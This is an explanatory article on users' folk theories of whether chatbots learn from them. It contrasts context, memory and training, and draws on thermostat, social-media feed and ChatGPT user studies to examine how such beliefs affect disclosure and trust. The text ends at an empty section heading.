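# Folk theories of how chatbots learn from individual users, and their effects on trust

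## Folk theories, trust, and the ways a chatbot can change with its user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, which are large mathematical functions that take in text and produce a likely continuation. People who use a chatbot for months form their own ideas about what happens to the things they tell it. Some think it forgets everything, while others think it keeps notes or that their chats train it for everyone. Some feel that it is getting to know them much as a friend would. Researchers call such ideas folk theories. These theories can affect what people confide to a chatbot and how readily they act on its advice.

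*User as Engram* (Li, 2026), a paper on storing personal facts in language models, describes an invented user, Maya, who has talked to her AI assistant for most of a year. The assistant now has her cardiologist's name, her severe allergy to penicillin and her switch to a vegetarian diet in 2024. A real Maya might well feel that her chatbot knows her, and might wonder whether it has changed through talking with her, as a doctor changes after a year with one patient. Consumer chatbots in late 2026 mostly don't change in this way. The product keeps some notes on Maya, but the model behind it is the same one that other customers use.

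### Folk theories and mental models

Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the classic study of a mistaken but workable belief about a machine, defines the term "folk theory". A theory is "folk" if a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from one another, whereas specialists learn their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. It is a "theory" if it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior. The related term "mental model" refers to one person's inner picture of how one system works. Neither term implies that the belief is false or that the person who holds it is a layman. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories, sometimes alongside their technical knowledge.

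Kempton studied how people understand home thermostats. He interviewed 30 Michigan households in general terms and 12 people in more depth, and he had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses. He found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady, which heating engineers regard as simplified but right. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. One man, Bill, compared it to a gas pedal. If he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air fast, then turn it down again. But the furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting only makes it run longer.

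Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. The estimate is rough because it rests on his own dozen informants and two small surveys, one of residents of 38 houses in Wales and one of 43 students in Massachusetts.

Bill's house still gets warm, and the valve theory leads people to some sound habits. They expect higher settings to burn more fuel, which is true because a warmer house loses more heat through its walls, so they see the point of turning the heat down at night. One informant's husband held the more accurate feedback theory but wrongly reasoned that this saves nothing because the furnace must reheat everything in the morning. However, people who think of the dial as a valve adjust it more than they need to, and they waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down.

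The evidence that these beliefs cause people to keep adjusting their heating is weaker than the evidence that people hold them. Kempton had no interviews from the homes where settings were recorded, and he acknowledged that household disagreements over the temperature could produce the same pattern. Beliefs can also have little effect on settings that people seldom change. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed radiator settings in 47 flats for 12 months and found that about a quarter of households rarely or never adjusted them.

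Bill also called himself ignorant about thermostats, shortly before giving a complete account of how they work. During the interview he developed a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it. People may therefore deny having a theory when they have one, and a single correction may not last long. Seeing the system operate did seem to help, since people who could see it chose the feedback theory on their own.

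A chatbot gives Maya much less to see. She sees only its replies, which can change for reasons that have nothing to do with her. OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that the software picks words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. The company may also have switched to a new model overnight. Kempton began from the observation that people strive to connect related events and make sense of them. When a system hides its causes, people have to guess at the connections or give up. The news site Quartz, in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, reported on a study of people using a similarly hidden system, which chooses the posts Facebook shows them. One participant, who could not work out how to make her cousin's story appear, told the researchers, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

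### Where a user's words go

Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that she is allergic to penicillin. Her remark can affect later replies through the current chat, the chatbot's memory, settings and files she supplies herself, or the training of a later model.

Within a chat, the chatbot can use what the user said earlier because the product sends the conversation to the model again for every reply. The model receives a block of text, called the context, which contains the conversation so far and anything else the product adds. From the context and its weights (the numbers set by training), the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights don't change during this process. If Maya mentions penicillin at the start of a chat and the chatbot avoids it ten messages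 later, that is because the product sent her first message again along with the latest one. The context has a maximum length, and as Lin notes, the model can use earlier material only while it still fits.

A chatbot product with memory stores information outside the model and puts it into the context of a new conversation. Li describes two common methods. In one, software extracts facts from the user's chats into a file of ordinary sentences and places the file in the context. In the other, called retrieval, software searches a larger store when the user asks a question and fetches the pieces that seem relevant. Either way, Maya's chat next week may or may not begin with a hidden line of text about penicillin. OpenAI warns that memory does not retain every detail from every conversation, and that ChatGPT determines what is relevant to a given response.

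Settings, files and connected accounts work in much the same way, except that the user deliberately supplies the material. Maya can write standing instructions about her diet, upload a medical letter or link her email. Linked email is the most likely to startle her, because it contains things she never told the chatbot. A reply that mentions next Tuesday's appointment could feel like intimate knowledge, even though the chatbot found the appointment in an email from the clinic.

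Unlike all of these, training on chats changes the weights. The company uses conversations to adjust a later model, which then serves everyone. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it," unless the user opts out. It also promises models that are "better at solving your specific problems". This means that a shared model improves on the kinds of problems people bring to it, but a reader could easily think that the model adapts to her.

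Maya's allergy is unlikely to come back to her through training. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data and says its models keep no copies of what they train on. That second claim is overstated, since, as Lin observes, language models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word. But if a detail about Maya did surface this way, a stranger could come across it just as she could, so it would be a privacy problem and have little to do with the chatbot getting to know her.

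### The private model that many people imagine

The company could also keep a separate version of the model for Maya and retrain its weights on her conversations. The model itself, and not only the text it receives, would then differ from everyone else's. This comes closest to the everyday meaning of "it has learned about me".

As of December 2026, no mainstream consumer chatbot appears to retrain its model for individual users. Memory files and retrieval are the main methods in deployed products, according to Li, and both leave the model's weights unchanged. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists retraining among the research methods for personalization (adapting replies to information about the individual user), but reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have adopted persistent memory. Companies do not publish everything about their systems,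 so this conclusion rests on what they and researchers describe, and products could change.

The method exists in laboratories, usually as a LoRA, a compact set of adjustments that engineers train on one person's facts and add to the shared weights. Li tested it on a small model with 20 invented users and found that training on a user's facts more than tripled the model's error on text unrelated to that user. Training that makes "Dr. Vasquez" a more likely answer changes numbers that the model also uses for everything else. The damage was much less visible in models already trained to follow instructions, the kind that chatbots run on. Between 0% and 20% of users of those models got worse answers to questions that required reasoning about their facts, compared with 85% on the small model. Li is promoting a rival method, so the comparison deserves some caution. A company would also have to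 store and run separate adjustments for every customer. A shared model is cheaper because its training is a one-time cost spread over billions of user sessions, as the essay *The next paradigm* notes in passing.

Some companies still want to build private models. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the founders of Engram, a start-up not involved in Li's paper, imagine a world in which everyone has a model that is always training. For now, Engram sells to organizations. In the company's launch announcement, co-founder Dan Biderman said of present-day AI, "How you use it has almost no effect." Biderman has a commercial interest in this claim, and it leaves out memory, but it is roughly accurate as a description of the weights.

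### Two opposite errors

Lin's paper sorts common mistakes about language models into six groups, one of which is a pair of contradictory beliefs about memory. Some people treat the chatbot as an ever-growing diary that learns from their conversations and keeps their secrets. Others, often with a little technical knowledge, believe it is "stateless", producing each reply in isolation, and that any continuity is an illusion created by the interface. Both beliefs are partly true, since products do store information about their users and the weights do stay fixed during use. But both confuse the weights, the context and the storage outside the model.

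Lin proposes asking where a given product stores information, how it reuses it and under what policy, instead of asking "does the model remember me?" Storage and reuse are separate questions because a product can store information without reusing it. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories and are not used to train models, yet OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A user who assumes a chat is gone because the chatbot will not bring it up again is therefore mistaken. It is also a mistake to expect that switching off training will stop memory, since these are two different settings.

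Lin criticizes the American Psychological Association for telling authors that the organization running a generative AI "will likely have access" to whatever they enter. In Lin's view, this lumps together products that store and reuse data in very different ways. That analysis is fair, but the warning still seems like sensible advice for an author who does not know which kind of account she has. Like the valve theory, it is crude but mostly safe to act on.

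Kempton's way of judging a folk theory, by what it leads people to do, also works for chatbots. Suppose Maya believes that she has a private model. She will state her preferences clearly and correct mistakes, and since memory may pick up both, her replies may well improve even though her theory is wrong. But when she opens a new chat to ask what to take for an infection, she doesn't mention her penicillin allergy because she assumes the chatbot already knows about it. If the allergy isn't in the context, the model has no information about it. Someone who believes that the chatbot forgets everything would have typed it in again.

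### Trust and reliance

Whether Maya comes to harm depends on what she does with the answer. Trust and reliance are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will serve the user well when she cannot be certain of it. Reliance is behavior, acting on what the system produces, and over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong. Maya might trust her chatbot about medicines and never need to ask it about them. She might also distrust it but follow its advice anyway because it is midnight and the pharmacy has closed. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot therefore measures something different from watching whether they take its advice.

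*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) begins with the usual psychological definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another party. With industrial machines, those expectations concern performance. Operators learn a machine's limits in formal training, and their trust grows as they watch it work. Trust is calibrated when it is high for tasks the system does well and low for tasks it does badly. Trust can be too high or too low, and a user who trusts too little rejects good advice.

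Gulati and Oliver argue that chatbots upset this process because fluent, polite conversation triggers habits of judgment that people developed for one another, so trust comes faster and with less checking. Their paper reports no new experiment, so the size of the effect remains open. One habit they list, the halo effect, bears directly on memory because people who notice one good quality assume others. When a reply gets the cardiologist's name right, Maya learns only that the product had the name on file, not whether the chatbot can judge a drug interaction or what the company does with her medical details. She would do better to judge each of these on its own record.

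Gulati and Oliver add that a company may lose some trust by being open, because people who know little about how a chatbot uses their data may feel more comfortable with it than people who know a lot. If they are right, a drop in trust after an honest explanation can mean that users now understand the system more accurately, and a company that measures only trust in its product would count the drop as a failure.

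## Studies of what people believe about social media feeds

Much of what researchers know about folk theories of software comes from studies of social media, especially Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts users see when they open the site. Facebook's software picks those posts from everything published by a user's friends and the pages the user follows. In the mid-2010s many users didn't know this, so researchers could observe people finding out and see whether openness about a hidden system reduces trust in it as much as Gulati and Oliver's argument suggests.

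### Finding out about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, a sample that roughly matched the US population on age, gender, race and income. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend, Sarah, had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Of the 40, 25 (62.5%) said it would. These participants did not know that a filter existed, and when they missed a friend's news they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or logging in too rarely.

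The researchers had built a tool called FeedVis, which showed participants two columns side by side. One contained every story that their friends had posted over the past week or less, and the other contained only those that Facebook had shown them. Fifteen of the 25 participants were very surprised at the length of the first column. Some had also drawn conclusions about friends whose posts they hadn't seen. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. One had thought that a friend closed her account because of family trouble. The woman whose remark became the paper's title had never seen a post from one friend and had taken this to mean that they weren't close.

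Nineteen participants, some of whom had known about the filter all along, were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what they had missed. Many of them stopped being angry when they looked more closely, because much of the hidden material consisted of things like birthday greetings between other people. Over the course of the study, 21 participants came to appreciate the filter. When participants could rearrange the results in FeedVis, they moved an average of only 17% of the stories between "shown" and "hidden". They objected more to how the filter treated particular people. On average, they thought 43% of their friends should appear more or less often, and they felt this most strongly about family.

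Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied, 83% of whom said they had changed how they used Facebook. Many had switched to a setting that lists posts by time, or had become choosier about clicking "like" because each click might affect what they saw next. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and the other six were less satisfied. One participant, the woman who had misjudged her friendship, stopped using Facebook altogether because she felt the company had lied to her.

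These are people's own reports, there was no comparison group, and nobody knows what the ten who didn't answer thought. Still, the initial shock passed for most people, which doesn't fit a simple story in which explanation destroys trust.

The fifteen participants who had known about the filter beforehand opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the rest, and all of them had tried to adjust the feed through its settings. They had not used Facebook longer than the others and did not have more friends there. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, since Facebook shows such people how many users each post reached. Looking at a system's output for years seems to teach people little about it. Acting on the system and watching the result may teach them more, though curious people may simply do more of both.

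The 62.5% figure is a poor guide to Facebook users in general. In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Taina Bucher (2016) cites a 2015 survey by Rader and Gray in which 75% of 464 respondents did not think they saw everything their friends posted, and only 8% thought they did.

### Ten theories of one feed

While they looked at FeedVis, participants kept offering explanations. In a second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues sorted these explanations into ten folk theories. According to the personal engagement theory, the more a user interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts she sees. The title refers to one user who held this theory and would "like" a post, then hide it, to avoid hearing about the subject all the time.

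Other participants thought that posts with many likes and comments reach more people (the global popularity theory), that plain text reaches more people than photos (the format theory), or that the feed follows the user's settings and clicks on "hide" (the control panel theory). Some guessed that the software chose at random. Others thought of Facebook as an all-seeing and unknowable power, which the researchers named the Eye of Providence theory. Quartz reported that one man who held this theory saw very liberal posts from friends in his feed and concluded that Facebook had detected his own politics.

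The researchers also asked participants how they would change their feeds. Participants based their plans on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel, and eight of the 40 could think of nothing to do. They may have used these two theories because each involves something a user can try. Someone who believes in an all-seeing eye can explain any feed after the fact, but the belief doesn't help her decide how to change it.

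FeedVis had what the 2016 paper calls seams, visible hints in an interface that reveal part of how the automation works. Some designers prefer seamless products, which hide it. Participants who saw the seams could form theories quickly. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), a later paper on how to explain algorithms to users, adds that seams helped people come up with several theories and compare them. The researchers had no full account of the algorithm to check the theories against, because Facebook does not publish how its feed works and the software weighed close to 100,000 factors, by a count that Eslami and colleagues cite.

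### Where the theories come from

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) studied how people arrive at these theories in ordinary life. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 around a Midwestern university about who gets to see their posts on Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, whichever they posted to most. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on an index card and asked the participant to arrange the cards into a picture of how the platform works. Then they offered extra cards with factors from earlier research.

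Nearly all participants (89%) based their theories on the platform itself. An exchange student with friends in Singapore ruled out location as a factor because posts from friends in the States did not come first. Another participant reasoned that Facebook's software must take content into account because the site offers a button for seeing less "content like this". Half combined this with outside information, mostly from friends, partners and news articles. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments mattered, and became sure when a boyfriend who had read about it on Reddit confirmed it.

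The card exercise also gave some idea of how firmly people held their theories. The researchers judged 17 theories (61%) malleable and eight (29%) rigid, and could not classify the other three. One person, who claimed to understand 10% to 20% of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in the second round. Another stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observation, with little influence from others. The 61% may overstate how easily people change their minds, because participants who added a card may just have been going along with the interviewer who handed it to them. Revised theories may also not last, as when Kempton's informant Bill forgot his improved theory of thermostats.

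### When the feed changes

People can react strongly to a change that hasn't happened. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ranked by an algorithm for relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest, coded about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the hand-coded tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

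The researchers concluded that people resisted the rumored change because it violated their expectations. People had a settled idea of what Twitter was for, such as following a match or an earthquake as it happened, and the change threatened it. But only 13% of the reactions named a specific expectation that the change would violate. Another 31% expressed only anger, which the researchers took as a sign of a vaguer expectation that Twitter would stay the same. That reading is reasonable but hard to test, because almost any complaint about change would fit it. The tweets also cannot show how many people minded, because contented users were unlikely to use a hashtag announcing the death of Twitter.

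Fewer than a quarter of the tweets contained any theory about the algorithm. Most were as vague as the one in the paper's title, while a minority included a specific criterion, such as popularity or Twitter's own interests. DeVito and colleagues count both kinds as folk theories. Their definition, which many later studies use, covers any informal idea people develop to explain what a technology does or what will result from it. This definition is broader than Kempton's because it includes general dread as well as mistaken ideas about how a technology works.

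Real changes can be harder to notice than rumored ones. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, describes an imaginary closeted woman who depends on Facebook both for a local queer community and for careful contact with her intolerant family. She believes that Facebook shows posts to people with matching interests, so she fills her queer posts with tags that wouldn't interest her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something she can't see and the tactic fails.

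DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users through seven weeks of prompts and follow-up interviews to see how they coped with platform changes. The way they revised their theories depended on how sophisticated the theories were to begin with and on their overall relationship with the platform, including what DeVito calls its perceived "spirit". The study counts something as a change if the user perceives it and thinks it matters to her, whether or not the company altered anything. That definition suits chatbots because users can easily see ordinary variation in replies as a change.

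### The feeling of being known

Bucher was more interested in how algorithms make people feel than in how people explain them. Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about the Facebook algorithm, then questioned 25 of the people who had written them, mostly by email. One of them, Jessa, had just moved to New York and was sleeping on a leaking air mattress when Facebook showed her an ad for air mattresses. One morning she was drinking Nespresso when an ad for Nespresso appeared, which she called a "whoa" moment.

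Bucher accepts that the mattress ad may have been a coincidence but argues that its effect on Jessa was real. A system that serves hundreds of millions of people will show someone something every day that fits their life by chance, and that person will have good reason to feel watched.

Bad guesses could also upset people. Kayla, a student, had posted about being single and broke and had shopped for a baby shower gift. Facebook suggested dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side, and she joked that it took her for pregnant, single, broke and overweight. Lena had moved from rural Texas to New York and resented a feed that still reflected her high school friends. Several people responded by trying to influence the software. One hid posts to train it, Jessa clicked "like" on contradictory things to confuse it, and Lena posted more about the Democrats.

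Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people imagine and experience algorithms and what they do as a result. Bucher argues that the algorithmic imaginary also shapes the algorithm, because the software learns from users' clicks. That is plausible, but Bucher could not see inside Facebook's systems and did not measure the effect. The participants had also already tweeted about a striking encounter, so their stories are good evidence of what a "whoa" moment is like but not of how common it is.

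Some people go further and accept the software's assessment of them. *Progressive Disclosure* cites users of KnowMe, a personality assessment program, who were quick to trust its results over their own judgment of themselves.

### A friend who watches or a machine to train

Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, studied Spotify users in Costa Rica. They interviewed 30 people and ran four focus groups with another 22, who were asked to draw how Spotify arrives at its recommendations. They identified two main theories.

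In one folk theory, Spotify is a social being that watches its users. People who held this theory drew it with eyes, arms and a smiling face, and called it "my little buddy" or a stalker. They mostly accepted being watched, because a friend has to pay attention to know what you like. Pablo, a 23-year-old engineer, found it "a bit scary" but also said that Spotify always knew what he wanted. They also judged Spotify as they would a friend, and found it annoying when it kept offering songs they hadn't asked for. One woman, Maria, doubted that the friendship was sincere, since "he" was making money from it.

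The other theory is that Spotify is a machine that the user has to train. These participants drew Spotify as boxes and circles, and one called it a feedback control system. Juliana, a doctoral student, trained it by deleting songs she disliked, and said that after some years its recommendations rarely surprised her.

Both groups thought Spotify used listening habits, mood and the features of the music. Those who saw it as a friend thought it averaged the tastes of listeners like themselves, while those who saw it as a machine thought it narrowed its choices until they suited one person. Some participants held both theories or moved between them. Profession did not determine which theory people held, since some engineers saw a friend and some artists saw a machine. Siles and colleagues suggest that thinking of Spotify as a person makes people more willing to accept its recommendations, but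 they did not measure this.

They sampled heavy users, most with a university education, and focused on the two most coherent theories in their data. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, another study of Spotify users, found seven theories. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) studied Facebook's feed and Twitter by collecting metaphors from 3,375 people, then using statistics to group the metaphors in further samples of 1,547 and 1,597. The number of theories depends on how researchers sort people's answers, so a list of two or ten is best treated as a convenient grouping.

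### When people can predict an algorithm

Interviews cannot show whether a folk theory is accurate when the company keeps the real procedure secret. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, avoided this problem by choosing the algorithms themselves. In a preregistered experiment, they assigned 1,250 Americans to 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 people to each. Participants saw a feed of political posts ranked by their algorithm, without being told how it worked. They then practiced on pairs of posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. Afterward they took a test without feedback, on which random guessing would score 50%.

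The researchers had predicted that people would succeed only when an algorithm was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, as likes or insults do. It is compact if a person can hold it as a single idea. It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way, so that the posts it ranks as toxic are the ones the person would call toxic.

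The results strongly supported the prediction. Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% on the others. They scored about 80% on the hardest algorithm in the first group and about 62% on the easiest in the second. The complexity of the software mattered little. People did well on a ranking by severe toxicity, which takes a deep learning model to compute, and badly on a ranking by the proportion of commas, which hardly anyone thinks to look at.

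Participants who were wrong tended to err in the same direction. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44% believed that these counted. One woman got 87% right with a wrong theory. She always put the post with fewer words on top, but her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Like Kempton's valve theory, her rule worked because the wrong cause happened to correlate with the right one.

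Many others named several factors without saying how they combined, which made their theories nearly impossible to disprove. Popowski and colleagues note that earlier research, including DeVito's, treats such partial theories as often good enough for using a platform. They suspect that partial theories also make people overconfident, because nobody tests the whole theory.

The study's design partly explains the contrast between the two groups. The researchers decided in advance which algorithms met which criteria, and some of the failures were contrived, such as one that added a score for caring language to the proportion of commas. The session lasted about 20 minutes, and the algorithms never changed or adapted to the user. Popowski and colleagues think a personalized feed might be easy to grasp as "it picks what I like", but they did not test one.

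### From feeds to chatbots

Unlike feeds, chatbots work with the user on a task, so a closer comparison may be partly self-driving cars. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 drivers of such cars and heard that the car "sees", "hesitates" or becomes "overwhelmed". Such ideas had practical uses. One man kept the automatic system off around crowded boardwalks, based on his views of what the software could handle. Although the drivers could watch the car brake or swerve, they had no way to check their theories.

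The two Spotify theories apply to chatbots almost unchanged. Maya might think of her chatbot as a friend who is getting to know her, or she might patiently correct it, believing that she is training it. Either theory would be partly right, like the belief in a private model. "It is getting to know me" is available and compact by the standards of Popowski and colleagues, so it is the sort of theory people adopt first, though it may not predict anything.

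A Facebook user who suspects that the feed is hiding a friend's post can look for it on the friend's page. It is harder for a chatbot user to check how memory affected a reply. They would have to compare it with a reply to the same question generated without memory, and even then the two might differ by chance.

The larger difference is that users can ask a chatbot about itself, which they can't do with a feed. Facebook users had to infer the filter from gaps and odd juxtapositions, or hear about it from someone else. Maya can ask her chatbot whether it remembers her or learns from her and get a fluent answer in seconds. The answer comes from the product but reads like one from a well-informed friend, the kind of source that convinced the student with the boyfriend. But it may be wrong if neither the weights nor the context contains an accurate description of the product's memory. A chatbot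 also writes in the first person, whereas Spotify's users had to imagine the smiling face themselves.

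## Interviews and surveys on whether users think a chatbot learns from them

In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 regular chatbot users in July and August 2023, 18 who used ChatGPT and one who used Microsoft's Bing chat. These users had ideas about what the chatbot did with their words, even though ChatGPT had no memory feature at the time. OpenAI announced one only in February 2024, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Although the interviews describe an earlier product, several of the beliefs appear again in later studies.

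### Drawings from 2023

Each participant brought at least three of their own conversations and talked the researchers through them. Participants then drew diagrams of how they thought the chatbot turns a message into a reply and how the company uses messages to improve the service. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruiting materials to avoid a sample of people who already worried about it.

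Eight participants thought of ChatGPT as a super searcher that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Four had only a very vague idea of how it worked, and one of them called the process "some kinds of magic I don't know". Six, all with technical backgrounds, knew that a trained model produces the reply one word at a time.

The drawings of how the service improves are more informative about learning. Eight participants believed the company uses messages only to judge whether people liked an answer, so that popular answers come up more often. Ten believed the messages themselves become training material. Of those ten, eight expected the company to improve one model for everybody, as OpenAI was doing by default. The other two, P2 and P5, believed ChatGPT was improving a personal model for each of them.

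P5 noticed that the answers got much better over one long chat. They did improve, but because of the growing context rather than any change in the model. P2 hesitated to share her ChatGPT account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the model's training. Her caution would make more sense today, when two people on one account might also share the chatbot's memory.

P2 was also reluctant to show ChatGPT her short stories, in case it used them as inspiration for other people. A private model could not do that, so she seems to have believed the model was shared when she thought about her fiction, but private when she thought about the quality of her answers.

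The two women also protected themselves differently. P2 asked only for general advice, while P5 was one of four participants who did not remove or disguise personal details before typing. When the researchers explained that a model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to strangers, P5 was surprised and became more worried. Belief in a private model may encourage people to confide, but P5 is only one person, and P2 held the same belief and was among the most guarded people in the study.

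Participants who thought that messages served only as ratings found it hard to imagine such a leak. One of them, P1, couldn't see how a zip code in her message might affect a future answer. P17 could imagine a leak because the programming assistant Copilot had filled in a classmate's school ID when he typed the classmate's name. When he asked ChatGPT to proofread an unpublished paper, he pasted in only one or a few sentences at a time, in case it remembered the whole paper.

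Most participants in a study by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues did not know that they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats. One man, P15, accepted the loss of privacy in exchange for a useful service and called it "a fair game". Zhang and colleagues reasonably disagree, because many participants misunderstood how the chatbot used their data.

### Four ideas of memory

Once ChatGPT had memory, researchers could ask people about storage as well as training. Another team, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the retrieval method that Li describes. They found four ideas among the interviewees of what ChatGPT's memory is.

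Some participants in this study thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one chat. P5 said it exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues." People with this idea open a new chat when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. One designer did this after ChatGPT kept changing some code to fit the first request, regardless of later requests. This works, but anything the product has saved to memory can still carry over.

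Shuning Zhang and colleagues argue that belief in a buffer gives people a false sense of security, so they confide things they expect to vanish. The researchers did not measure whether these participants disclosed more than others, so their claim is a plausible guess. The belief is also useful because people who hold it will repeat a fact such as Maya's allergy.

Other participants thought that memory extends the model's training. P3 imagined the system gathering new information and then "conducting further training" on it. P16 wondered whether the company relabels old chats and puts them into the model, and worried that this happened "from the very beginning". People with this theory fear that something they typed will reach other users and that nobody can remove it. They confuse memory with training, which a company can run separately, but their fear has some basis because companies do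 train on chats.

A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, described memory as actively selecting and summarizing information. P18, who studied software engineering, imagined ChatGPT analyzing a conversation, extracting the points worth remembering and placing them in "a separate 'memory'". This is close to Li's description of software that extracts facts into a file.

This more accurate theory did not put people at ease. P18 doubted that deleting a memory on the screen removed it from the company's database. P12, who thought of memory as ChatGPT's own summary of what users type, rejected the feature and wanted each task to be independent. A system that can summarize can also draw conclusions about users, and several participants disliked that idea even more than storage. P6 was certain the chatbot could work out his profession from his questions, and P11 compared being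 subject to such inferences to "running naked". These reactions fit Gulati and Oliver's suggestion that people who know more about how a chatbot uses data may feel less comfortable with it. However, the study compares only a handful of people, who probably differed in other ways too.

The remaining group admitted they did not know. P9 said so outright, and P11 was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all. P7, who did AI research, had never used the memory feature. P10 had switched it on but had never opened the page that lists what it has stored.

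P10 also explained that it is hard to do better than guess because ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memory it has used: "Maybe it defaults to use all memory?"

Participants still saw benefits in the feature. Students liked not having to repeat the background of a long assignment. P15 thought a chatbot with memory would be "like someone who knows you", and the researchers report that this sense of companionship often outweighed worries about privacy.

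Users also differ in who they think receives their information. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports on 21 Americans who went through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then drew where their information went. Four of them saw Gemini as a separate party that collects information and passes it on. Their trust in Google did not extend to the chatbot, and one assumed that Google stored his details more safely than the "bot" did. Another four saw Gemini as just an interface to Google and extended their trust in the company to it. An interview question about trust in "the chatbot" therefore means different things to these two groups.

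### Looking at the stored memories

Many users have never looked at what their chatbot has stored. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what the chatbot remembered about them. The researchers call this a negative expectancy violation, meaning that the system did something the person didn't expect and didn't like.

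Participants thought that ChatGPT, unlike a person, never forgets, and they saw its memory as more detailed, accurate and unemotional than human memory. They thought both kinds of memory help to build a relationship. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), a study of chatbots that conduct survey interviews, reports a similar view of machine memory. One participant refused to give personal details because a person might eventually forget them, "but a chatbot will never forget".

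This view overestimates the product, which does not retain every detail. A person who expects perfect recall may hold back things the software would never have saved or, like Maya, may leave out a fact she wrongly assumes it has.

The way memories arise helps explain the surprise. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 stored ChatGPT memories and found that in 96% of cases the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that were phrased differently, but the proportion is so high that this can hardly matter.

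Not all users are upset by what a chatbot has saved about them. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) observed another 20 users building personal websites with ChatGPT and then interviewed them. Fifteen knew that information could pass from one chat to another, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Six had no saved memories. The other 14 read theirs and mostly found them accurate, though some memories were out of date or came from a single conversation that the user thought unimportant.

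Participants had mixed feelings about the chatbot's memory. One was alarmed to find a date of birth in it and said they would delete it. Another was content to be remembered, saying, "As long as they can personalize, I'm happy". Several liked the chatbot remembering a project but not remembering them. One said, "I want it to feel like a machine ...".

Both studies found that people often don't know what ChatGPT has stored, but their findings differ on how much people mind. The setting may be one reason. A person building a website about herself can immediately see why a chatbot should know her career history, while someone who reads the same facts during an interview about privacy, with no task to use them for, may see only that a company has them.

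The website study also suggests that people notice some kinds of personalization more easily than others. Thirteen of the 20 said that ChatGPT had tailored its work to them, and all 13 gave examples from the text, such as a list of skills it had filled in for them. Nobody mentioned the design or the code. In separate automated tests, the researchers found that telling a model a made-up user's age and gender could also change colors, layout and code structure. Users who believe a chatbot used what it knows about them probably base that belief on facts they recognize in its replies.

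### Confiding in a companion

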